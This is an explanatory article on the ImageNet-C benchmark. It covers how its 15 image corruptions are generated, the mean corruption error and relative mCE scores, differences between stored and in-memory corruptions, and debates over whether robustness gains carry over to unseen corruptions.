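# ImageNet-C: scoring image classifiers on corrupted images, and how far gains carry to other corruptions

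## Corrupted images and why classifiers fail on them

ImageNet-C is a test for image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one category from a fixed list. It uses ordinary photographs that an algorithm has degraded with noise, blur, simulated weather or digital artefacts such as JPEG compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it with 15 types of corruption at five strengths each. The corruptions leave the correct label unchanged, so a photograph of a dog is still labelled "dog" after fog is added. Researchers have since greatly reduced the error on these images, and much of the debate about the benchmark is over how well their improvements carry over to corruptions outside the original 15.

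### Classifiers, ImageNet and error rates

A classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label. The classifiers here are neural networks with 1,000 outputs, one per category, and the category with the highest output is the network's first guess. A training procedure uses labelled examples to adjust the network's numerical weights, a little at a time, until the outputs agree with the labels, so nobody has to write rules for recognising each category.

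The examples come from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the images were collected by querying search engines in several languages for each noun in a large dictionary of concepts, then paying online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. A yearly contest used 1,000 of the categories, with one label per image. Since 2012 the contest data have consisted of 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per category) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. Some categories differ only in small details. For example, 120 of them are dog breeds, and the details that distinguish two terriers are presumably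 among the first that blur removes.

The split matters because a network can memorise the images it trains on, so it has to be tested on other images. The test labels are secret, so researchers commonly use the validation images as their test set. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) did so for most of the experiments in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. ImageNet-C consists of degraded versions of the same 50,000 validation images.

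Top-1 error is the share of images for which the first guess is wrong. Top-5 error, which the contest used for its ranking, counts a mistake only when the correct label is missing from the five highest-scoring categories. ImageNet-C results use top-1 error. On the uncorrupted images, Hendrycks and Dietterich give a top-1 error of 43.5% for AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, and 23.9% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network of the design that won in 2015. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. The organisers retired the classification track after the 2017 contest.

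### When the test images differ from the training images

Those error rates are for images collected in the same way as the training set, so both sets can be treated as samples from one distribution. A classifier in use will often receive images from a different distribution, a mismatch called distribution shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the new test set contains only unmodified photographs, such as new pictures of the same categories, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images. ImageNet-C is a synthetic shift. Its advantage is that the alterations are exactly defined and work on any image, so everyone can run the same test.

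Image classifiers are much less accurate on corrupted images. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a ResNet-50 with standard training labelled 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly. A ResNet-50 gets about 76% of the uncorrupted images right. Some of the corrupted images are hard for people too, but Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people can cope with snow, blur and pixelation, even in combinations they haven't seen before. They also cite an earlier study in which Hosseini and colleagues made Google's commercial image-recognition service fail by adding impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

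A better classifier will usually do better on degraded images because it is better overall, so high accuracy on those images is not enough to show that it is robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy under a distribution shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still one point more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points and the first loses five. Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a model's accuracy on the shifted images exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

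### Why accuracy falls

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that nothing in ordinary training rewards robustness. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) adopts this explanation from earlier work. Training rewards the use of any pattern that correlates with the correct label in the training images. If the correlation also holds in the validation images, the error rate stays low even if the pattern has little to do with the object. Yin and colleagues point to an artificial case with handwritten digits, in which the position of a single pixel encodes the label. A network trained on such images can score very well by using the pixel, but it does poorly once the pixel is removed.

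Real photographs contain less obvious versions of that pixel. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images filtered to keep only the finest variations in brightness and colour (the high frequencies). These images look almost blank to people, and the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to make anything visible in print, but the classifiers still got about 50% of them right. When only the coarsest variations were kept, the images looked like globs of colour and accuracy was still above 30%. Parts of an image that people hardly notice therefore contain a good deal of usable information, and blur removes fine detail while noise obscures it.

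Classifiers can use such cues, but the cues may not explain every failure. Other researchers emphasize texture. Local surface patterns such as fur or weave predict the category well, but weather or compression easily distorts them. Others relate robustness to the thickness of the boundary between categories in the network's decision rule. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) surveys these accounts and notes that several assumptions about which biases make a network robust did not hold up in large-scale evaluations by Gavrikov and Keuper (2024). The paper itself looks for the cause in how particular patterns inside the network respond.

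Yang and colleagues found that what a network's early layers compute from clean and corrupted copies of an image is most similar near the beginning of training and less similar afterwards. Freezing those layers early raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting them to an earlier state partway through training raised it to 43.1%. This looks like good evidence that standard training itself causes some of the errors on corrupted images, but it leaves most of the gap to clean accuracy unexplained.

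### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. Write $f$ for the classifier, $D$ for the distribution of images $x$ with true labels $y$, and $C$ for a set of corruptions $c$, each of which turns an image $x$ into a degraded image $c(x)$. The corruption robustness of $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

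In words: pick a corruption, apply it to the images, find the probability that the classifier still returns the true label, and average that probability over the corruptions. (The 2019 paper prints the formula with a bracket out of place; *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) restates it as above.)

A classifier's average error on corrupted images depends on how often each corruption occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the weights to approximate real-world frequency, but nobody has a good estimate of that frequency, and it would differ between a phone app and a car. Researchers instead weight all corruption types equally, so fog counts as much as JPEG compression. The benchmark's main score, the mean corruption error, also divides the error on each type by AlexNet's error on that type.

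Adversarial robustness, which had received far more attention by 2019, concerns the worst case. An adversarial example is an image to which someone has added a tiny change, computed for a particular classifier, that makes the classifier get it wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the corresponding quantity as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ is a measure of its size and $b$ is a small budget. Read literally, this takes a single change $\delta$ for all images at once, whereas attackers normally compute a new one for each image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make the per-image sense explicit: adversarial robustness is the probability that no misclassified point lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of a randomly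 chosen image.

Unlike the usual adversarial perturbations, corruptions aren't limited to small changes. Dense fog, for example, alters nearly every pixel by a lot. Corruptions also aren't tailored to the classifier, so every model is tested on the same image files.

Ford and colleagues argue that the two properties are nonetheless closely related, at least for random noise. They first consider a classifier whose decision boundary is a flat plane. If it mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value, then the nearest misclassified point lies at distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from the clean image, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. For a 1% error rate and $\sigma = 0.1$, this distance is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy lies much further away, because small changes in thousands of pixel values add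 up. For an image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small photographs with 3,072 values each, the typical distance is 5.54. A 1% error rate on these noisy copies therefore implies that some misclassified point is more than 20 times closer to the clean image than a typical copy is. Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues measured several on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distances were close to the flat-boundary prediction.

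I would not stretch this result from noise to corruptions in general.

Adversarial training, which feeds a network adversarial examples as it learns, helps against noise and many kinds of blur. However, Yin and colleagues cite a fall in accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% with adversarial training on the most severe contrast corruption in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) concludes that adversarial robustness does not necessarily transfer to corruption robustness, or the reverse.

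Measuring the average case fits the benchmark's purpose, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications, where images can be corrupted without any attacker. They cite speech recognition as a precedent, since researchers there had long worried more about street noise and background chatter than about malicious audio. In vision, Yang and colleagues list common cases such as fog and poor light for autonomous systems, and scanner differences and patient movement in medical imaging. Safety is the motive for the benchmark, but the 2019 experiments all use photographs of everyday objects, so a low error on them does not show that a car's camera system is safe.

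### Why the corruptions have to be new

The most common way to make a classifier more robust is data augmentation, which means training it on randomly altered copies of the training images. Cropping and mirroring are routine. Other methods add noise, shift colours or repaint the image in another style. Each copy keeps the original label so that the network learns to give the same answer for every copy of an image.

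Augmentation also makes a fixed test easy to beat, since anyone who knows that the test contains fog can add fog to the training images. The resulting score would be a poor guide to performance on other corruptions, because earlier studies had found that training on one distortion gives little protection against others. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well classifiers handle novel corruptions, as people do when they see a new Instagram filter. Their 2018 preprint, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption type and strength. The 2019 version only discourages the practice and asks researchers to state clearly if they have done it, while allowing training on other distortions such as uniform noise.

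Leaving the 15 corruptions out of training may not stop a network from training on images that resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one simple type of edit each and tested them on motion blur, which none of the edits included. Networks trained with geometric edits did much better than one trained on clean images, while networks trained with colour edits did no better. The geometric edits probably helped because the training recipe overlays several altered copies of an image, and a few slightly shifted copies overlaid this way look very much like motion blur.

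A method overfits to the corruption types when it improves results on the fixed 15 corruptions by more than on dissimilar ones, even though nobody trained on the test corruptions. Keeping the validation photographs out of training prevents a network from memorising their labels, but the network can still overfit to the corruption types.

Mintun and colleagues describe robustness to corruption as a second learning problem, on top of learning to classify images. The augmentations are the training set, the corruptions are the test set, and the classifier must learn to ignore such changes. This second problem has very few examples. ImageNet has over a million training images and 50,000 validation images, but ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic edits. With so few examples, a method can do well on the test by luck, or because its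 designers kept whichever version scored best. Hendrycks and Dietterich foresaw this kind of selection and supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues object that these are too similar to the original 15 to be an independent check.

Detecting overfitting to ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions requires a second set of corruptions that is unlike them and about as hard for an ordinarily trained network. If the second set were much harder or easier, a method's gain could change because of the difficulty of the images rather than overfitting.

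## How the ImageNet-C images are made

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, at five severities from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). This gives 75 corrupted copies of each photograph, or 3.75 million images in total. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions they regard as common in real images and sorted them into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital.

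The published ImageNet-C code fixes the exact operations. The software library yamle contains a copy, but its developers adapted it to other image sizes and rewrote the motion blur. A standard image has 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 150,528 values in all. For most corruption types, the code first rescales these values to run from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full intensity).

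### Noise

Gaussian noise imitates the grain of pictures taken in low light. For every value $x$ the code draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution and adds it:

$$y=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,x+\varepsilon)\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The minimum and maximum set any result outside the valid range to the nearest limit. The standard deviation $\sigma$ rises with severity, from 0.08 at severity 1 to 0.38 at severity 5. A mid-grey value of 0.5 hits one of the limits nearly one time in five at severity 5, but practically never at severity 1.

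Shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete units, so a sensor's count fluctuates. For a colour value $x$, the code draws a Poisson random count with mean $cx$ and divides it by $c$. The constant $c$ falls from 60 at the lowest severity to 3 at the highest, where a colour value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Impulse noise imitates bit errors by setting randomly chosen values to 0 or 1. It treats the three colours separately, so it leaves coloured specks rather than black and white ones.

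### Blur

Defocus blur imitates a picture taken out of focus, in which each point of the scene spreads into a small disc. The code builds a disc-shaped grid of equal weights $K$ that add up to 1, softens its rim slightly, and replaces each value with the weighted average of its surroundings:

$$y(i,j)=\sum_{u^2+v^2\le r^2}K(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v).$$

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a disc of radius $r$ centred on it, separately for each colour. The radius is 3 pixels at severity 1 and 10 pixels at severity 5, so the disc covers 29 and 317 pixels respectively, before its edge is softened. The blur preserves broad areas of colour but removes most texture finer than the disc.

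Motion blur imitates a fast-moving camera by averaging pixels along a line at a random angle. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards an object by averaging the photograph with enlarged copies of itself. The largest copy is about 10% larger than the original at severity 1 and 30% larger at severity 5.

To make frosted glass blur, the code blurs the image lightly, swaps pixels at random with others up to four positions away, and blurs the image again. ImageNet-C groups this corruption with the blurs, but Mintun and colleagues found that it acts more like noise for the training methods they examined, probably because of the random swaps.

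### Weather

Fog is the most elaborate of the 15 to compute. The code first generates a cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, a technique for making random landscapes. It fills a square grid, whose side must be a power of two such as 256, from coarse to fine:

1. Set the corners of the grid to 0.
2. Set the centre of each square to the average of its four corners plus a random offset.
3. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of the four nearest known points plus a random offset.
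4. Halve the spacing, shrink the range of the offsets, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every point has a value.
5. Rescale the grid so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1.

Call the finished pattern $h$. The code then combines it with the photograph as

$$y=(x+t\,h)\,\frac{m}{m+t},$$

where $t$ is the thickness of the fog and $m$ is the largest value in the photograph, usually close to 1. With $m=1$, the mildest fog ($t=1.5$) leaves the photograph 40% of its original contrast, and the strongest ($t=3$) leaves it 25%. The pattern $h$ is the same for all three colours, which makes the fog grey.

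Severity also changes the texture of the fog through a decay setting $d$. Each round of the algorithm divides the range of the offsets by $d^2$. At severity 1 the range falls to a quarter each round and the fog is smooth, while at severity 5 it falls only to about half, which leaves more fine structure and makes the fog patchier.

To make snow, the code enlarges a field of random values, keeps only the highest as flakes, smears them along a slanting line and adds them to a whitened version of the photograph. Frost, which forms on lenses and windows, is a weighted sum of the photograph and a random crop from a picture of real ice. The code lists six such pictures but only draws from the first five. Brightness simulates changes in daylight by adding a constant to the brightness channel, and very light areas turn into flat patches where they reach the maximum value.

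### Digital

The contrast corruption moves every pixel value towards the image's average for that colour, leaving only a twentieth of the original variation at severity 5. Pixelation shrinks the image, from 224 pixels wide to 56 at severity 5, and then enlarges it again. JPEG compression saves the image at a very low quality setting.

Elastic transformation skews the whole image and then shifts each pixel by a random amount, smoothed so that neighbouring pixels move together. The smoothing width drops from about 18 pixels at severity 2 to about 2 pixels at severity 3, so the distortion changes from gentle bending to fine ripples.

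### What a severity level means

The settings below are those in yamle for full-sized ImageNet images.

| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | count scale $c$ | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Defocus blur | disc radius $r$, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
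| Fog | thickness $t$ | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog | decay $d$ | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | share of variation kept | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Pixelation | width after shrinking | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| JPEG compression | quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

The same severity level can lower accuracy much more for one corruption type than for another. When Ford and colleagues tested InceptionV3, an ImageNet network with ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 67.3% under the mildest fog to 51.0% under the strongest, and from 68.2% under the mildest contrast reduction to 9.7% under the strongest. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a wide range of severities, which they describe as running from negligible to "pulverizing".

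*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, on the grounds that it alters the images too drastically. This objection matters because the test assumes that a corruption leaves the correct label unchanged, and that assumption is least certain to hold at severity 5.

Corruptions in the real world also vary at a fixed strength, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could. Every foggy image has its own cloud, and every motion-blurred image its own angle. Six of the 15 types involve no random draw at all: defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. For those, each severity is a single fixed operation, which a network could learn exactly if it met it in training. (The companion test, ImageNet-P, uses sequences of slightly changing frames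 instead of separate images.)

### Training rules and the four extra types

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruption types because the score would then overstate the network's robustness. They allow any other training set and distortions outside the list.

These rules depend on the names of the corruptions, which is a loose way to define what counts as new. Uniform noise looks much like Gaussian noise, but training on it is allowed. Ford and colleagues trained an InceptionV3 on Gaussian noise and left that corruption out of its average score. But the network's accuracy also rose from 38.7% to 67.5% on shot noise and from 38.0% to 66.4% on impulse noise. Both stayed in the average, so leaving out Gaussian noise did not remove the advantage of training on it.

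Researchers also need corruptions for choosing between versions of a method. For this purpose Hendrycks and Dietterich supply one extra type per group:

- Speckle noise (noise) adds random values that grow in proportion to the brightness of the pixel.
- Gaussian blur (blur) averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives distant ones less weight.
- Spatter (weather) covers parts of the image with drops, which are water at severities 1 to 3 and mud at 4 and 5.
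- Saturate (digital) makes colours paler at severities 1 and 2 and stronger from 3 upwards.

For speckle noise, the code supports Mintun and colleagues' objection that the extra types are too close to the test. Shot noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x/c}$. For a white pixel ($x=1$), before the code cuts off values above 1, this is 0.13, 0.20, 0.29, 0.45 and 0.58 at the five severities, compared with 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60 for speckle noise. The two differ more in dark areas, where speckle noise fades faster, but tuning a method on speckle noise is in effect tuning it on shot noise. Gaussian blur is similarly close to defocus blur, because both replace a pixel with an average of its surroundings. Spatter and saturate look less like anything in the test, so the objection is weaker for them.

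Some papers also include the extra types in the test. Ford and colleagues' average on small images covers 15 types, but with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. Taori and colleagues and *SwordBench* count all 19 types as ImageNet-C. Anyone who tunes a method on the four extra types and then reports a 19-type score has tuned on part of the test.

A better tuning set would need corruptions unlike the 15 in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues later selected ten such types from 30 candidates.

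### Stored files and corruptions computed in memory

Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files. An image with Gaussian noise has therefore also been lightly compressed, and an image in the JPEG category has been compressed twice. Testers can avoid the extra compression by applying the corruption code to the clean photographs in memory and passing the result straight to the network.

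Ford and colleagues found that results can differ greatly depending on whether the corruption is computed in memory or read from the released, compressed files. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, their noise-trained InceptionV3 was right 57% of the time on images corrupted in memory and 10% of the time on the released files. In one example, the network labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence, then labelled it "submarine" with 52% confidence after compression, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

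The effect is more serious for comparisons between networks than for any one score. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, files | Noise-trained, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | 34.7% | 37.7% |
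| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 32.9% |

Training on noise appears to gain 27 points on Gaussian noise when images are corrupted in memory, but less than four on the saved JPEG files. The network had presumably learned to ignore noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and JPEG compression, which works on small blocks of the image, gives the noise a structure that was absent in training. On the mildest fog, the noise-trained network was about two points worse than the ordinary one in memory but about a point and a half better on the files.

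The stored files include compression, which usually follows noise in a real camera, but they therefore don't measure the effect of noise alone, so neither version is the correct one. For comparing methods, it matters more that everyone uses the same version. The project's README, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, states a strong preference for the stored files because every network is then tested on exactly the same images. Computing the corruptions in memory draws new random noise each time and leaves out the compression.

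Researchers have not all followed this advice. Mintun and colleagues computed every corruption in memory and note that this can affect results, especially for corruptions that alter fine detail. Taori and colleagues scored the saved files and the in-memory versions separately. Their list of 38 corruptions consists of the 19 types in both versions, minus the in-memory version of glass blur, plus a greyscale conversion. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even if both papers call the test ImageNet-C.

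### CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C

Testing a network on 3.75 million images is slow, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also released smaller versions. CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruption types and five severities to the test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide and fall into ten categories. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 categories and images 64 pixels wide. They also released versions for CIFAR-100, for ImageNet reduced to 64 pixels, and for networks of the Inception family, which take larger images.

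Each version uses the same severity numbers but different settings. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation of Gaussian noise runs from 0.04 to 0.10, so its strongest level lies between the first and second levels on ImageNet. The thickest CIFAR-10 fog has the same thickness setting as the thinnest ImageNet fog. Weaker settings are reasonable because a tiny image has less detail to lose, but they mean that a score at severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C cannot stand in for one on ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C avoids the storage problem because its files hold uncompressed pixel values.

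### MNIST-C and the choice of corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich justify each of the 15 corruption types by its real-world cause. Mu and Gilmer (2019) built a similar test, *MNIST-C*, from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose its corruptions differently, starting with 31 candidates from earlier work and keeping 15.

For each candidate, they first looked for a strength that made networks less accurate but left the digit readable to a person, and used that single strength instead of five levels. They then trained networks on various combinations of the 31 corruptions to see which ones caused the same failures, and avoided keeping several that did. They also required that a corruption could plausibly occur in practice. Seven of the final types are modified from ImageNet-C, including shot noise, fog and spatter. The other eight include rotation,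 shifting, an inverted stripe down the middle of the image, and a filter that reduces the digit to its outlines. That filter's effect is hard to imagine in a photograph of a digit, so they seem to have applied the realism requirement fairly loosely.

A simple network read 99.2% of the clean digits correctly but only 91.2% of those in MNIST-C. Mu and Gilmer attributed the drop to a real weakness of the network, since people can easily read most of the digits it got wrong. They also used the 31 candidate corruptions to test the effect of training on the test corruptions. Fine-tuning the network (continuing its training) on a single corruption restored full accuracy on that corruption, and fine-tuning on all 31 together raised the average accuracy to 98.0%. When they fine-tuned it on 30 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, the average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

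## The mean corruption error and what it measures

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates, one for each corruption type at each severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich combine them into one number, the mean corruption error (mCE), by comparing the classifier's errors with AlexNet's on each type and averaging the results. They also define a relative mCE, which compares how much accuracy the classifier and AlexNet lose when the images are corrupted. Progress up to 2019 looked quite different on the two scores.

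### The formulas

Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) of $f$ on that type is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mCE is the mean of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores exactly 100, and lower is better.

Each corruption type's error is divided by AlexNet's because some types are much harder than others. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five severities, ranges from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even an imaginary one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the mCE is simply the mean of the error rates, called the average corruption error.

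The mCE is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so an mCE of 80 does not mean an error rate of 80%. A network that mislabelled every corrupted image would score about 129, because AlexNet labels some of them correctly.

The relative mCE is meant to separate robustness from general accuracy. A classifier that loses little accuracy to corruption can still have a high mCE if it makes many mistakes on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore subtract each network's clean error before dividing:

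$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^5\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

The relative mCE is the mean over the 15 types. The 2019 paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so it is unclear whether to subtract the clean error at every severity or only once. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) writes the subtraction inside the sum, as above, and the published scores fit only that version.

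### A worked example

On Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error is 88.6% and ResNet-50's CE is 80. ResNet-50's error is then $0.80\times 88.6\approx 70.9\%$. Its clean error is 23.9%, so noise adds 47.0 points. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, so noise adds 45.1 points. The relative CE is $47.0/45.1$, or 104. (Subtracting the clean error only once would give about 83, which is not the published figure.)

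The table repeats the calculation for three more corruption types. The errors and rises are computed from rounded scores, so they can be off by a few tenths of a point. The last column lists the published values.

| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error | AlexNet rise | ResNet-50 rise | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 70.9% | 45.1 | 47.0 | 104 |
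| Elastic transformation | 64.6% | 85 | 54.9% | 21.1 | 31.0 | 146 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 46.7% | 17.2 | 22.8 | 132 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32.2% | 13.0 | 8.3 | 62 |

On JPEG compression, ResNet-50's error rate is 14 points lower than AlexNet's, yet its relative CE is 132. AlexNet's error rises only 17 points from clean images to JPEG-compressed ones, and ResNet-50's rises 5.6 points more, which is a large difference in proportion. The relative CE is most sensitive on the corruptions that raise AlexNet's error least. For example, one point of error on brightness changes a network's relative CE nearly four times as much as one point on impulse noise.

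### The first results

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. Simonyan and Zisserman introduced the VGG networks in 2014. "BN" marks a version with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training. DenseNet and ResNeXt are later designs related to ResNet. A DenseNet layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, and a ResNeXt layer processes its input along several parallel paths.

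| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

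From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the mCE fell mostly because general accuracy improved, and that robustness to corruption "in itself" had barely changed.

If corruption did not raise a network's error, its error on every corruption type would equal its clean error, and its mCE would be about 1.29 times that error, or 56 for AlexNet and 31 for ResNet-50. Corruption accounts for the remaining 44 points of AlexNet's mCE and 46 points of ResNet-50's, so all of ResNet-50's improvement over AlexNet comes from its lower clean error. ResNeXt-101's mCE consists of 27 points from clean error and 35 from corruption, so it is more robust than both networks as well as more accurate.

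If a network makes more mistakes on clean images and the same number on corrupted ones, its relative mCE falls. ResNet-18 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images and on each of the 15 corruption types, yet its relative mCE is lower, and therefore better (103.9 against 105.0). A network with a higher error on clean images also has less accuracy to lose, so AlexNet's error can rise by at most 56.5 percentage points, and ResNet-50's by 76.1.

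An alternative measure is the share of a network's correct answers on clean images that become wrong when the images are corrupted. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, use this measure for ImageNet-C and call it the attack success rate. It can be estimated from clean and corrupted accuracy alone, but Zimmerli and colleagues found this estimate to be about three points too low on average, because models correctly label a few corrupted images that they got wrong when clean. The 2019 tables imply an average accuracy on ImageNet-C of about 21% for AlexNet and 39% for ResNet-50, so AlexNet loses about 63% of its correct answers and ResNet-50 about 49%. By this measure, robustness improved between 2012 and 2015.

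Whether ResNet-50 is more robust than AlexNet depends on whether one counts the points of accuracy lost or the share of accuracy lost, and I don't think either is obviously right. Someone choosing a classifier for poor images can ignore the question, since the average error on those images already includes the clean error. The relative scores are more useful for testing whether a new design or training method does more than raise accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues also try to isolate this effect.

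### Attempts to lower the score

Using a larger network was the simplest way to lower the mCE. Going from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 lowered it by 7 points, and going from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 lowered it by 6. To test the idea that simpler models generalise better, Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried CondenseNet, a pruned relative of DenseNet. Its mCE was 80.8 at a clean error of 26.3%, and rose to 84.6 after further pruning. These results suggest that simpler models generalise worse to corrupted images.

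Multigrid networks and MSDNet, which process an image at several scales in parallel, had mean corruption errors of 73.3 and 73.6, with slightly higher clean errors than ResNet-50. Most of the Multigrid networks' advantage was on noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that a network can suppress pixel noise more easily if it has a coarse view of the image alongside the details.

Images can also be cleaned up before they are classified, for example with a form of histogram equalisation that evens out the contrast in each region of the picture. After five further passes through the training set on images treated this way, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5, with small gains on nearly all corruption types.

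Denoising did worse, raising the mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich used non-local means, which replaces each pixel with an average over similar-looking patches elsewhere in the image. They set the filter's strength from an estimate of how noisy the image was, which should have left clean images almost unchanged. They attribute the result to the filter removing fine detail even from images without noise, so that slight blurring on the other corruptions outweighed any gain on the three noise types.

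Stability training, which pushes a network to give similar outputs for an image and a noisy copy of it, failed too. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried it with uniform noise at several strengths, and every version had a higher mCE than the ordinary ResNet-50, even though three of the test corruptions are noise. Both failures support testing on many types of corruption, since a test with only noise would probably have made the denoising filter look successful.

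### The choices inside the average

All 15 corruption types count equally in the mCE, so the three noise types and four blur types together make up almost half the score. This hardly matters for an ordinary network. ResNet-50's mean CE is 82 on noise, 81 on blur, 69 on weather and 78 on the digital types, and weighting the four groups equally would raise its score only from 76.7 to 77.2.

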